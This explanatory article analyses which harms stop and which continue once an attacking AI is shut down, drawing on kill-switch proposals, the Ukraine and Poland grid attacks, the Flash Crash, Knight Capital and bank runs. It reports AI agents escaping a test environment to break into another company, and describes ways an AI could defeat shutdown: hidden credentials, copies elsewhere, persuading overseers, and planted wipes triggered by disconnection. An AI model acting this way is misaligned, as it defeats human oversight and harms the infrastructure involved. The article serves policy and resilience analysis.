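# Self-propagating and attacker-dependent harms after an AI attack is stopped

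## What stops and what continues when an attacking AI is shut down

Shutting down an artificial intelligence (AI) system in the middle of an attack stops only the harms that depend on the system continuing to act. For example, the system can no longer send false commands to a power grid. But a computer worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help, keeps spreading, as does a contagious disease. Being able to switch the AI off therefore limits how much harm the false commands can do, but not how much the worm can do.

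In a hypothetical attack, an AI system breaks into the control network of a regional electricity company and sends commands that open circuit breakers, the switches that connect power lines to the grid. Staff close the breakers, and the AI opens them again. A transformer burns out at one substation. The AI also releases a worm that spreads among office computers and erases files on every machine it reaches. On day three, the firm that runs the AI discovers the attack, disconnects the AI's servers and cancels every password the AI held. No other copy of the AI is running. By then the worm is on 100 computers.

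The false commands stop when the AI is shut down. Engineers close the breakers, which now stay closed, and most customers have power again within hours. The streets supplied by the wrecked transformer stay dark until it is replaced. The worm keeps spreading because it runs on the infected computers and never depended on the AI's servers. On day four it reaches offices that had no trouble the day before.

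### The test and the four kinds of harm

One question sorts these harms: if the attacker vanished now, would new harm still occur, and would it grow? There are four kinds.

- Attacker-dependent harm continues only while the attacker keeps acting. A prank caller who rings a shop all day blocks its telephone line, and when he gives up, customers can get through.
- Self-propagating harm has a cause that makes further copies of itself without the attacker. A child brings head lice to school and then stays at home for a week, during which the lice move from head to head.
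- Residual harm outlasts the attacker but does not spread. A vandal runs off and the shop window stays broken.
- Shutdown-triggered harm is harm that the attacker prepared in advance and that the attempt to stop the attacker sets off. A blackmailer leaves letters with a friend, who is to post them if the police make an arrest.

The prank calls stop once the caller is gone, but the lice remain and may spread to more people. The broken window also keeps causing harm, because rain comes in every night until someone repairs it, but it does not break other windows. Shutdown-triggered harm needs more care because the attacker's disappearance causes it. In the imagined attack, a hidden program on the electricity company's computers might wait for a daily signal from the AI and wipe the control software if no signal comes. Disconnecting the AI would then stop its own actions but also trigger the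 wipe.

The four names describe types of harm, and a single weapon can cause several of them. The imagined worm's spread is self-propagating harm, while each disk it erases is residual harm. The answer also depends on when someone applies the test, because shutting down the AI before it released the worm would have stopped nearly all of the harm.

Cascading blackouts are harder to classify. When one power line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which then overload and fail too. The damage grows for a while after the attacker has gone, although nothing copies itself. The cascade stops when no more equipment is overloaded, so it is closest to residual harm whose full extent takes time to appear.

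### Three tasks in one phrase

"Stopping the attack" can mean stopping the AI, stopping the process that the AI began, or repairing the damage. Different people do these jobs, at different speeds.

Stopping the AI is up to whoever controls its servers and accounts. The stop time is the moment from which it can no longer act. Stopping a worm is up to the owners of all the infected machines and the company whose software has the flaw. The containment time is when the worm's spread begins to shrink, which may be long after the stop time. Repairing the damage is up to others, such as manufacturers who replace transformers and office staff who restore files from backup disks, if they have them. Some harm can't be repaired, such as the death of a patient during a blackout.

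Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security researcher at the University of Toronto, said in an interview that appeared in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that whoever deployed an AI agent (a program that acts on its own over many steps) can stop it by denying it computing power. But if the agent has spread a worm, he said, defenders would have to interrupt all the copies at once, "device by device by device".

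Small businesses face the same problem in everyday work. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and it does not correct customer records the agent has already changed. To repair this residual harm, someone has to check whether the money has left and correct the records.

A victim can also end the harm to itself before anyone identifies the attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. So defenders can work on stopping a harmful process before the attacker is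 stopped, and they would be foolish to wait if the process is a worm.

### How fast a spreading process grows

The reproduction number, R, describes how a self-copying process spreads. It is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. If 100 people with a cold pass it to 300 others, R is 3. Each round of infections is larger than the last when R is above 1, and smaller when R is below 1, until the spread dies out.

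R depends on surrounding conditions as well as on the germ or worm. Suppose an infected computer infects four vulnerable machines a day, and its owner takes half a day to notice and disconnect it. Then R is 2. If the owner takes a quarter of a day, the same worm has an R of 1. Defenders can lower R by cleaning machines sooner, blocking the paths between them, or repairing the flaw so that fewer machines are vulnerable.

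The generation time, which is the average time between one infection and the infections it causes, determines how fast infections spread at a given R. If R is 2, five rounds of infection produce the same number of cases whether each round lasts an hour or four days, but defenders have only five hours to act in the first case and twenty days in the second.

On day three, the AI is gone and the worm is on 100 machines. We assume these machines are a single generation that has not yet infected any others. The table shows the next five generations for R = 0.5 and R = 2. The numbers are averages, rounded to whole machines.

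| Generations after the stop time | New infections, R = 0.5 | Total, R = 0.5 | New infections, R = 2 | Total, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (already infected) | 100 | 100 (already infected) | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 25 | 175 | 400 | 700 |
| 3 | 13 | 188 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 6 | 194 | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| 5 | 3 | 197 | 3,200 | 6,300 |

With R at 0.5 the total creeps towards 200 and never passes it. The reason is a short piece of algebra. The final total is

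S = 100 × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …).

Multiplying both sides by R gives the same series without its first term, so S − R × S = 100 and S = 100/(1 − R). When R = 0.5, S = 100/0.5 = 200. The formula holds only when R is below 1, and the total rises steeply as R approaches 1. An R of 0.9 gives a total of 1,000 machines and an R of 0.99 gives 10,000, so a worm that is dying out can still do most of its damage after the stop time.

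With R at 2, the series has no final total. The worm has infected 6,300 machines after five generations and keeps spreading until defenders act or it runs short of susceptible machines, meaning those it can still infect. If 50,000 machines were susceptible at the start, growth would have to slow before the eighth generation, because unchecked doubling would by then require more than 51,000. Once half of those machines have been infected or repaired, half of the worm's attempts fail and R falls from 2 to 1. New infections then decline from one generation to the next.

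Defenders can bring that moment forward. If they repair three quarters of the vulnerable machines, R drops from 2 to 0.5. Suppose they finish two generations after the AI is shut down, when the worm has infected 700 machines, 400 of them in the latest generation. Those 400 lead to about 400 more infections, and the outbreak ends near 1,100. If the repairs take five generations, the total is about 9,500, even though the AI was shut down at the same point.

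The date of the shutdown affects the calculation only by setting how many machines are infected at that point, here 100. If the firm had stopped the AI one generation earlier, the worm would have started from 50. That would halve the final total if R is 0.5. If R is 2, it would delay the spread by one generation, and the final total would be much the same unless defenders used the extra time. However, if the AI was helping the worm spread, by planting it in new networks or rewriting it to get past defences, the shutdown also lowers R, perhaps below 1.

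### How recent writing treats the off switch

Proposals for an AI "kill switch" were common in 2026. A bipartisan US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, when Hall asked researchers what such a switch would be in *What even is an AI kill switch?* Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide one is close to impossible.

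Most of this writing is about whether anyone could shut the AI down. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects that a superintelligent system would talk the people in charge out of using a kill switch, according to Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI*. Companies are also working on shutting AI down quickly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a procedure at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flags an agent as dangerous, and staff must pause it unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

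*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed treatment of this kind. It describes six increasingly drastic measures and why each might fail. They range from monitoring, through cancelling the agent's passwords and shutting down the model or the building that houses it, to cutting the electricity supply. The agent may hold passwords that nobody knows about, copies may be running on machines outside the developer's control, and backup generators may keep a data centre going after the grid connection is cut. The paper also says that a shutdown is unlikely to work if the agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown.

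All of these failures delay the shutdown, which is a separate issue from what continues after it. In the white paper's example, an agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extorts payments disguised as consulting fees. Shutting down the agent would end the extortion. The money already paid would be lost, and the extra accounts would still need closing before another intruder found them, but the harm would not keep growing. A later shutdown would allow more harm but would still end the attack.

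Other writers also tend to choose examples in which a shutdown would end most of the disruption. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and is attacking the electricity grid. Hinton, in remarks reported in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, expects a "Chernobyl" for AI, a temporary blackout of power or financial systems, and adds that "we could recover from it". Planes may crash before the shutdown, and those deaths are permanent, but the disruption in both examples comes mainly from a system that is still issuing commands.

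In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine how AI might contribute to human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Their failure-mode analysis traces each route to disaster and identifies the barriers that would have to fail. They grant that switching a system off is often practical and effective. But they say the simple argument for shutdown assumes that people identify the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that interrupting it does not create a greater hazard.

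Their main point is that stopping a component is different from stopping the process it takes part in. Several copies of a model may be running, its outputs may already have passed into other automated systems, or people may have acted on them. Switching off the original system may then help without ending the wider process. Once the effects have spread, they write, stopping the source may prevent further damage "while leaving earlier consequences intact". The harm can also grow after the AI is no longer active. In a vulnerable enough system, one action could start failures that continue through existing dependencies, as when a power cut takes down communications, which then slows the repair of the power cut.

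Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who claims such a chain is possible must specify the first action, how the harm travels, and which barriers would have to fail. They give no worked case themselves, and their equations are schematic, with no measured values. They also write mostly about disruption passing from one sector to another, which is a different mechanism from a worm or a germ that copies itself. The difference affects the size of the damage, because a disruption of this kind can reach only what depends on the thing that failed, whereas a copying process with R above 1 grows until it runs short of hosts or someone intervenes.

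They and Papernot also note that as hospitals, banks and public offices come to rely on AI, cutting off its computing power will halt their legitimate work too. Stopping the AI causes this disruption, but it is not shutdown-triggered harm in the sense used here, because no attacker set it up to happen on shutdown. Organisations can reduce the disruption by keeping a way to work without the system.

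Perez, writing as a lawyer, divides his proposed reform along similar lines. One layer is meant to ensure that people can stop a dangerous system. The other, which he calls adaptation, prepares for harms that occur anyway, including when a stop fails. The imagined worm belongs under adaptation even though the stop in that scenario worked perfectly.

### Why cases without AI count as evidence

Few real attacks by AI systems have run long enough and ended cleanly enough to show what happens afterwards. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 he kept, about 80 per cent involved no stop, which leaves roughly 240 in which to study what a stop achieved. Most of the evidence on worms, blackouts, market crashes and epidemics therefore comes from attacks and accidents that did not involve AI.

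It bears on the question because the test removes the attacker. What follows depends on the thing released and on the world it is loose in: how many machines have the flaw, how quickly their owners repair them, how many people are immune, how long a new transformer takes to arrive. A worm copies itself in the same way whether a criminal, an army or an AI wrote it. An author in prison and an AI without servers are in the same position afterwards, since neither can send the worm an update. (A worm that carried its own AI model would be another matter, because the attacker would then travel with it.)

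The older cases can show which harms continue after the attacker is stopped and what it took to end them, but they are a weaker guide to scale. An AI might find more flaws than human attackers have found, release several worms at once, or prepare more carefully for its own shutdown. Any of these could increase the number of machines infected at the stop time, the damage done to each one, or R, so a future outbreak could be larger than any so far.

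## The attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. According to *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017), this was the first publicly documented successful cyber attack on an electric utility's control system. It is also the clearest real case of harm through seized control. The intruders caused the blackout by operating the companies' own equipment, one command at a time, and could do so only while they were connected. A second attack, in December 2016, used a program that sent the commands automatically, and its makers may have intended it to cause damage lasting months.

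### The afternoon of 23 December 2015

By December the intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months and had working staff passwords. At 3.30 p.m. they began opening circuit breakers at the first company. They started on the second a minute later and on the third at about 4 p.m. They used the same screens as the companies' dispatchers, who were locked out and could only watch the cursor move from breaker to breaker.

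Staff needed several attempts to remove the intruders. At 4.10 p.m. staff at one company disabled the administrator account the intruders were using, but the intruders switched to a second one. Staff then shut down the whole control system and finally the remote connection. One company cut off remote access in time to save a single substation. Whitehead and colleagues estimate that the attack lasted about 60 minutes. With the control system off, nobody could close the breakers remotely, so technicians went to the substations and closed them by hand.

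*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official US account by the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, puts the number of affected customers at 225,000 but does not say how long restoration took. It relies on interviews because the US team could not examine the technical evidence itself. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, gives restoration times of three hours for Kyivoblenergo, which serves the area around Kyiv, and "several hours" for the attack as a whole. Whitehead and colleagues, engineers at an equipment manufacturer, give a maximum of six hours.

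These figures set an upper limit on the lost supply. One customer without power for one hour is one customer-hour, so the limit is

225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours.

The true figure is lower, because some customers got power back sooner. If everyone had waited only three hours, the figure would be 675,000. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the blackout was short and affected a very small share of the country's consumers.

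Most of that limit comes from the hours after the attack. The intruders were active for about one hour, which accounts for at most 225,000 customer-hours. The remaining 1.125 million come from the five hours in which technicians may still have been at work. Some of the harm therefore continued after the attackers lost access. An opened breaker stays open until someone closes it, and in that sense the last hours of the blackout were residual harm, of a kind that one visit from a technician can end. Without access, the attackers could no longer cut off more customers or reopen breakers that crews had just closed.

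The malicious software the intruders left behind could not continue the attack without them. News reports at first attributed the blackout to two programs found on the companies' computers, but SANS and E-ISAC concluded that neither could have caused it. One had helped the intruders get in, and the other slowed the repair. The intruders opened the breakers themselves, and no more opened after they lost their connection.

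If staff had taken longer to cut the connection, each extra hour would have added at most 225,000 customer-hours of lost power, provided the intruders reached no new substations. This kind of damage grows linearly with the delay, unlike damage from a spreading worm.

### What stayed broken

The intruders also destroyed equipment, and that damage lasted much longer than the blackout. At the substations, serial-to-Ethernet converters pass the control room's commands to the machinery. The intruders overwrote the converters' firmware, the built-in software they need to work, and the manufacturer could not repair them. SANS and E-ISAC call this "blowing the bridges." Even if the dispatchers had regained control of their computers, their commands would not have reached the substations.

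At the end of the attack, the intruders ran a wiper called KillDisk, which erased files and left computers at all three companies unable to start. In at least one case it also overwrote a component in a remote terminal unit, the computer through which a control room supervises a substation, and the manufacturer could not repair the component. Unlike NotPetya, the self-spreading wiper of 2017, KillDisk did not spread beyond the machines where the intruders had put it.

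The dead converters, the wiped computers and their joint effect on the companies' work are all residual harm. When the US government published its account in late February 2016, two months after the attack, power was back everywhere, but all three companies were still running "under constrained operations", in CISA's words. Customers may hardly have noticed, but a company that can't operate a substation remotely has to send a crew to every fault there, including faults that a dispatcher could once have dealt with in a minute. This burden lasted until the companies had rebuilt.

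The kind of harm depends heavily on how the attacker arranges it, as two smaller measures show. Automated calls from foreign numbers caused attacker-dependent harm by flooding the companies' telephone lines, so that customers could not report where the power was out. The intruders also scheduled the backup power supply of one company's servers to switch off later that afternoon. Once they had set the timer, the supply would have switched off even if they had vanished at 3.30. This harm was not shutdown-triggered, because the timer set it off rather than anything the defenders did.

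### The automated attack of December 2016

On 17 December 2016 a fifth of Kyiv lost power. This time the attackers targeted a transmission company, which carries high-voltage electricity to local distributors, and a program sent the commands instead of a person moving a cursor. *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, by Salazar, Castro and colleagues, studies this program, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride. The program needed no human feedback to send commands to grid equipment, so in principle it could work on a network with no outside connection. Such a program can also repeat its commands faster than an operator can reverse them.

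In 2015 the attackers had to stay connected to cause the blackout. The 2016 attack was automated, so the attackers could have disappeared once the program was running, and staff would still have had to find the machine it was running on and disconnect it. Shutting down an AI that had left such a program behind would not stop the program from opening breakers. The 2016 program did not copy itself, so it threatened only the equipment within its reach. Slowik (2018) describes how it also waited for a preset time after the attack on the grid, then erased configuration files and made the computer unable to start.

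Power returned after just over an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, so the second attack, though more sophisticated, did less harm than the first. The industrial security company Dragos, where Slowik worked, later argued that the attackers had meant the outage to be only the first step towards physical destruction.

The argument depends on protective relays, which detect a dangerously high current and disconnect the line before anything is damaged. The attackers had a tool for making a certain type of relay stop responding. Disabling relays does little harm while the power is off. But when operators switched the power back on, a surge could have passed through equipment that the relays no longer protected. The blackout then "may have stretched to months or longer", Dragos wrote in a passage quoted by SecurityWeek.

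None of this happened; the tool contained errors and disabled no relays, and the attackers reached fewer control systems than they had tried to. Slowik also acknowledged that a working tool might not have destroyed anything, because transmission networks have other safeguards. There is no known statement from the attackers about their aims, so the theory rests on the order of the steps and the lack of another good reason to attack the relays. It is a plausible account of what they intended, but weak evidence that they could have caused the damage.

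If the plan had worked, the harm would have been residual, because closing a breaker does not repair burnt-out transmission equipment. The operators' own attempt to restore power would have set off the damage. This resembles shutdown-triggered harm, except that the operators would have been ending the blackout, not stopping the attacker. Restoring power quickly kept the losses down in 2015, but here it would have risked damaging the equipment. The safe course would have been to check the relays first, which would have left customers without power for longer.

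Suppose that 225,000 customers, as many as in 2015, had been without power for 90 days while waiting for new equipment, and that engineers had found no other way to supply them. The upper limit on lost customer-hours would have been 225,000 × 24 × 90 = 486 million, 360 times the figure for 2015. Removing the attackers within the first hour would have barely reduced that total.

The attackers were also still free to prepare another attack after losing access ended the first. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* assesses with high confidence that the group behind the second attack had direct ties to the team that targeted Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015.

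### Destroyed controllers in Poland, December 2025

In Poland ten years later, attackers mostly destroyed control equipment without first using it to cut the power. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, they struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson.

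At the farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each site to the grid. They loaded corrupted firmware onto some remote terminal units, making them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. They reset the communication devices, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses. At some sites they also wiped the computer that displays the state of the substation. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely.

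The farms kept producing electricity because the turbines could turn without the controllers, and no customer lost supply. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt production, but losing all 30 sites would not have made the Polish grid unstable. Nearly all the harm at the farms was therefore residual, since the controllers' firmware stayed corrupted whether or not the attackers remained. At the large heating plant, the attackers tried to run a wiper, but security software blocked it.

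A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to an interruption in supply. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes how the attacker became active in the plant's network at about 5.30 a.m., stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down at around 7 a.m. Half an hour later, staff began restoring the systems. They reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control programs, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

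The attacker was still in the network at that point and stayed until about 10.10 a.m. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and the staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake, so they began repairs more than two hours before the attacker left. They could do this because they had the backups, and perhaps because they were lucky, since nothing in CERT Polska's reconstruction suggests that the attacker stopped the controllers a second time. In Ukraine, by contrast, when the intruders lost one account, they switched to another.

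### Grids without crews or spare parts

Power came back within hours in 2015 because the breakers still worked, technicians could operate them by hand without the control system, and there were enough technicians for the number of substations. A grid that lacks any of these would be without power for longer after the same attack, however quickly defenders removed the attacker.

When the number of repair crews is fixed, an attack on more substations also takes longer to recover from. Suppose a company has ten crews, and each crew needs one hour per substation, including travel. Restoring power at 50 substations then takes five hours. If an attack opens the breakers at 500 substations, with ten times as many customers, the same crews need 50 hours. Ten times as many people wait up to ten times as long, so the upper limit on customer-hours without power is a hundred times higher.

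The attackers of 2015 were also short of people. Whitehead and colleagues found no sign of automation and concluded that parts of the attack needed a team. An automated attacker, whether a simple program or an AI, could open breakers in many more places at once, while repair crews would still have to travel by road. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that neighbouring companies agree to lend each other help and equipment, but these agreements are of little use if the neighbours are under attack too.

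Crews also need to know where to go. Kyivoblenergo's screens were not working and its telephone lines were full, so it could not easily tell which places had lost power, and it said publicly that this had slowed its response. Some faults also take longer to fix than an open breaker. Unit 42, a security company's research team, describes an attack in which a program called FrostyGoop sent commands to industrial controllers, causing false measurements and malfunctions that took nearly two days to correct.

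When equipment is destroyed, how long the harm lasts depends on the supply of spare parts. Converters are small and easy to store, and SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to work out how many such devices they would need to regain control. Large machinery is harder to keep in reserve. Resilient Societies, a campaign group petitioning for new rules, estimates that replacing permanently damaged equipment would take months or years. The estimate is loose and comes from an advocate, but it agrees with what Dragos feared for Kyiv.

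## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the Knight Capital failure of 2012

A trading system can harm a stock market much as the intruders harmed Ukraine's grid, by sending orders that nobody should have sent. Two American incidents show what happens to the losses when such orders stop. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and recovered in a single afternoon. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital mistakenly traded billions of dollars' worth of shares. Neither was an AI attack. Regulators traced the first mainly to one very large sale when traders were already nervous, and the second to a technician who missed a server. Bank runs differ from these incidents because withdrawals can multiply after the event that started them is over.

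### The fall and recovery of 6 May 2010

Markets were already uneasy that day because of the European debt crisis. In the early afternoon, the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It sold about 35,000 of them between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In the same period, all "fundamental" sellers, those who wanted to reduce their holdings rather than just trade in and out, sold about 80,000 contracts. Fundamental buyers took only about 50,000. Short-term traders, who did not want to keep the contracts, bought the other 30,000.

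The E-Mini fell 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and the fall caused more selling. Many investors leave stop orders with an exchange, instructing it to sell automatically if the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level of the next stop order. Stop orders for only about 400 contracts caused the last six points of the fall, which took five milliseconds. Buyers were also withdrawing, and in a fund that tracks the same index as the E-Mini, the orders waiting to buy had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level.

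At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back, and the price rose by nearly 4 per cent in three minutes. The pause interrupted the chain of automatic sales and gave buyers a moment to see how low the price was, even though Waddell & Reed and everyone else could sell again once it ended. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, did not cause the crash, and that fundamental buyers eventually pushed prices back up.

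The crash might not have happened if the big seller had never started selling. Without its 35,000 contracts, the other fundamental sellers would have sold 45,000, slightly fewer than the buyers took. This estimate is rough, since some of the others probably sold only because the price was falling. Removing the seller at 2.45 would have done less, because by then stop orders were triggering each other. US authorities later alleged that a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed by manipulating the market, so a deliberate attacker may also have played a part.

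### Which losses stood

Investors who did not trade that afternoon recovered most of their losses within the day. The main indices closed about 3 per cent below the previous day's level, partly because of the bad news from Europe.

People who traded during the worst minutes could lose far more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the futures regulator, the CFTC, counted over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed, but many more trades at badly depressed prices stood, as FOW reported.

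Suppose a share was worth $40 before the crash. An investor who sold it for $10, 75 per cent below its value, got the share back. Another who sold for $20, 50 per cent below, permanently lost $20, which the buyer gained. Much of the lasting damage was therefore a transfer between investors, whereas nobody gains from hours without electricity. For the seller, the loss was residual harm because the recovery in prices did not undo it.

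### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its 2012 failure began with a software update, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

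The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The servers split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these out until the order was filled. Power Peg had once counted the shares so that it would stop at that point, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

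On 1 August customers' orders arrived carrying that signal. Seven servers processed them correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders long after the customers had received their shares. From 212 customer orders, the system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

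Staff then searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still contained Power Peg, so further customer orders triggered it there, and the fault spread from one server to all eight.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally built up a $3.5 billion position in shares it had bought and a $3.15 billion position in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

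### Rate times duration

The average loss was

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes = about $10.2 million a minute,

or roughly $170,000 a second. At that rate, stopping the system after 15 minutes would have kept the loss to about $153 million. For damage of this kind, the loss is close to the rate multiplied by the duration. The reason is that every unwanted order came from Knight's own servers. The orders moved prices, but they did not cause other brokers' servers to send unwanted orders of their own, so nothing was multiplying.

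The true rate varied. The SEC gives no figures minute by minute, and losses probably came faster after the failed repair. When the rate changes, the total is the sum of each period's rate times its length. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each faulty server lost $4 million a minute and that staff removed the new code after 35 minutes:

- one faulty server for 35 minutes: 1 × 35 × $4 million = $140 million
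- eight faulty servers for 10 minutes: 8 × 10 × $4 million = $320 million

These add up to the $460 million that Knight lost. If staff had left the seven good servers alone and still needed 45 minutes, the loss would have been $180 million. A mistaken repair can therefore cost more than a slow one, even when the harm doesn't spread by itself. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the system before looking for the fault would have ended the unwanted trading at once.

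Knight could also have shortened the incident without relying on anyone's judgement. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control. The positions grew to $6.65 billion, an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, they would have passed the limit in under a second.

After the orders stopped, Knight's final loss still depended on the prices at which it could get rid of its positions. A further 1 per cent move against it in every stock would have cost another $66.5 million. Knight's own trading had distorted some of those prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. Like the breakers left open in Ukraine, the positions were residual harm, and their size depended on how long the commands had continued. Knight later paid $12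 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### A bank run continues without its cause

A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash and invests the rest. For example, a bank that owes its depositors $100 million might have $10 million in cash, plus bonds it could sell today for $80 million, so it could pay out at most $90 million. It would pay withdrawals in full until the money ran out.

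| Withdrawn so far | Bank can still raise | Bank still owes | Available per dollar owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $90 million | $100 million | 90 cents |
| $40 million | $50 million | $60 million | 83 cents |
| $80 million | $10 million | $20 million | 50 cents |
| $90 million | $0 | $10 million | nothing |

Every withdrawal leaves less for those who wait, which gives them more reason to withdraw too. A rumour might start the run, but the withdrawals are then enough to keep it going. A run is therefore a self-propagating harm, although what spreads from person to person is a decision rather than a germ or a program.

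The run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mostly served technology firms and their investors, took two days. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* describes how, on 8 March 2023, the bank's parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and a plan to raise new capital. Depositors saw this as a sign of distress. About 94 per cent of deposits were uninsured, so most of the money was at risk if the bank failed. On 9 March customers withdrew over $40 billion. By the next morning the bank had told its supervisors that it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more that day, and California's regulator closed it. Fortune (2023), citing the regulator's order, reported that the bank had ended 9 March with a cash balance of minus $958 million.

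The withdrawals expected on the second day of SVB's run were at least twice those on the first, although the Federal Reserve's account mentions no new loss at the bank in between. The two days together came to about $140 billion, two thirds of the bank's assets, but the second day's $100 billion was a forecast, and the closure kept that money from leaving. The case is still good evidence that a run can accelerate without another shock. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could bring down a healthy bank with a false rumour, because SVB's losses were real and a denial would not have removed them.

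The speed of a bank run seems to depend heavily on who the depositors are. PBS, reporting on the Federal Reserve's review, said social media had caused a run that took hours, while runs in 2008 took days. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) argues that technology was probably not the main reason, since there is little sign that depositors in 1984 or 2008 were waiting for a faster way to withdraw. It gives more weight to how connected or similar the recent banks' depositors were.

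Deposit insurance also affects the speed of a bank run, because insured depositors have little reason to hurry. Washington Mutual, with 74 per cent of its deposits insured, lost about 10 per cent of them over 16 days in 2008. SVB had 6 per cent insured and lost more than 25 per cent, while Continental Illinois had 15 per cent insured and lost 30 per cent over ten days in 1984, according to the St. Louis Fed. These figures fit the explanation, but they cover only a few banks in very different circumstances.

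### Halts, cancelled trades and deposit guarantees

An attacker who sends false orders causes attacker-dependent harm while the orders continue, and leaves residual harm in the trades already made. If the orders trigger other people's automatic sales or frighten depositors into a run, part of the harm becomes self-propagating. Each of the usual remedies addresses a different part of the harm.

A trading halt stops the attacker's orders only until the market reopens. It is more useful against a chain of automatic sales, and a five-second halt was enough to break one in 2010. US exchanges also have much longer halts. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes rules that stop trading for 15 minutes if the whole market falls by 7 or 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20 per cent. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) records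 four market-wide halts in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. A halt does not remove bad news, so prices can start falling again afterwards. A market-wide halt probably would not have stopped Knight either, because its orders pushed some prices up and others down, and stopping them required cutting off that one broker.

Cancelling trades after an attack can reverse some of the residual harm and take back any profit the attacker made on those trades. How much it reverses depends on how far prices must move before exchanges cancel trades. If the threshold is 60 per cent and an attacker moves prices by 50 per cent, none of the victims' losses are reversed.

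A deposit guarantee removes depositors' reason to run. If the government promises to cover any shortfall, every figure in the last column of the table becomes a full dollar, and one person's withdrawal no longer threatens another's savings. In the terms used for worms, the guarantee lowers the reproduction number, and it can do so before anyone finds the author of the rumour. Closing a bank also stops withdrawals there, but it leaves customers without their money and may alarm customers of other banks.

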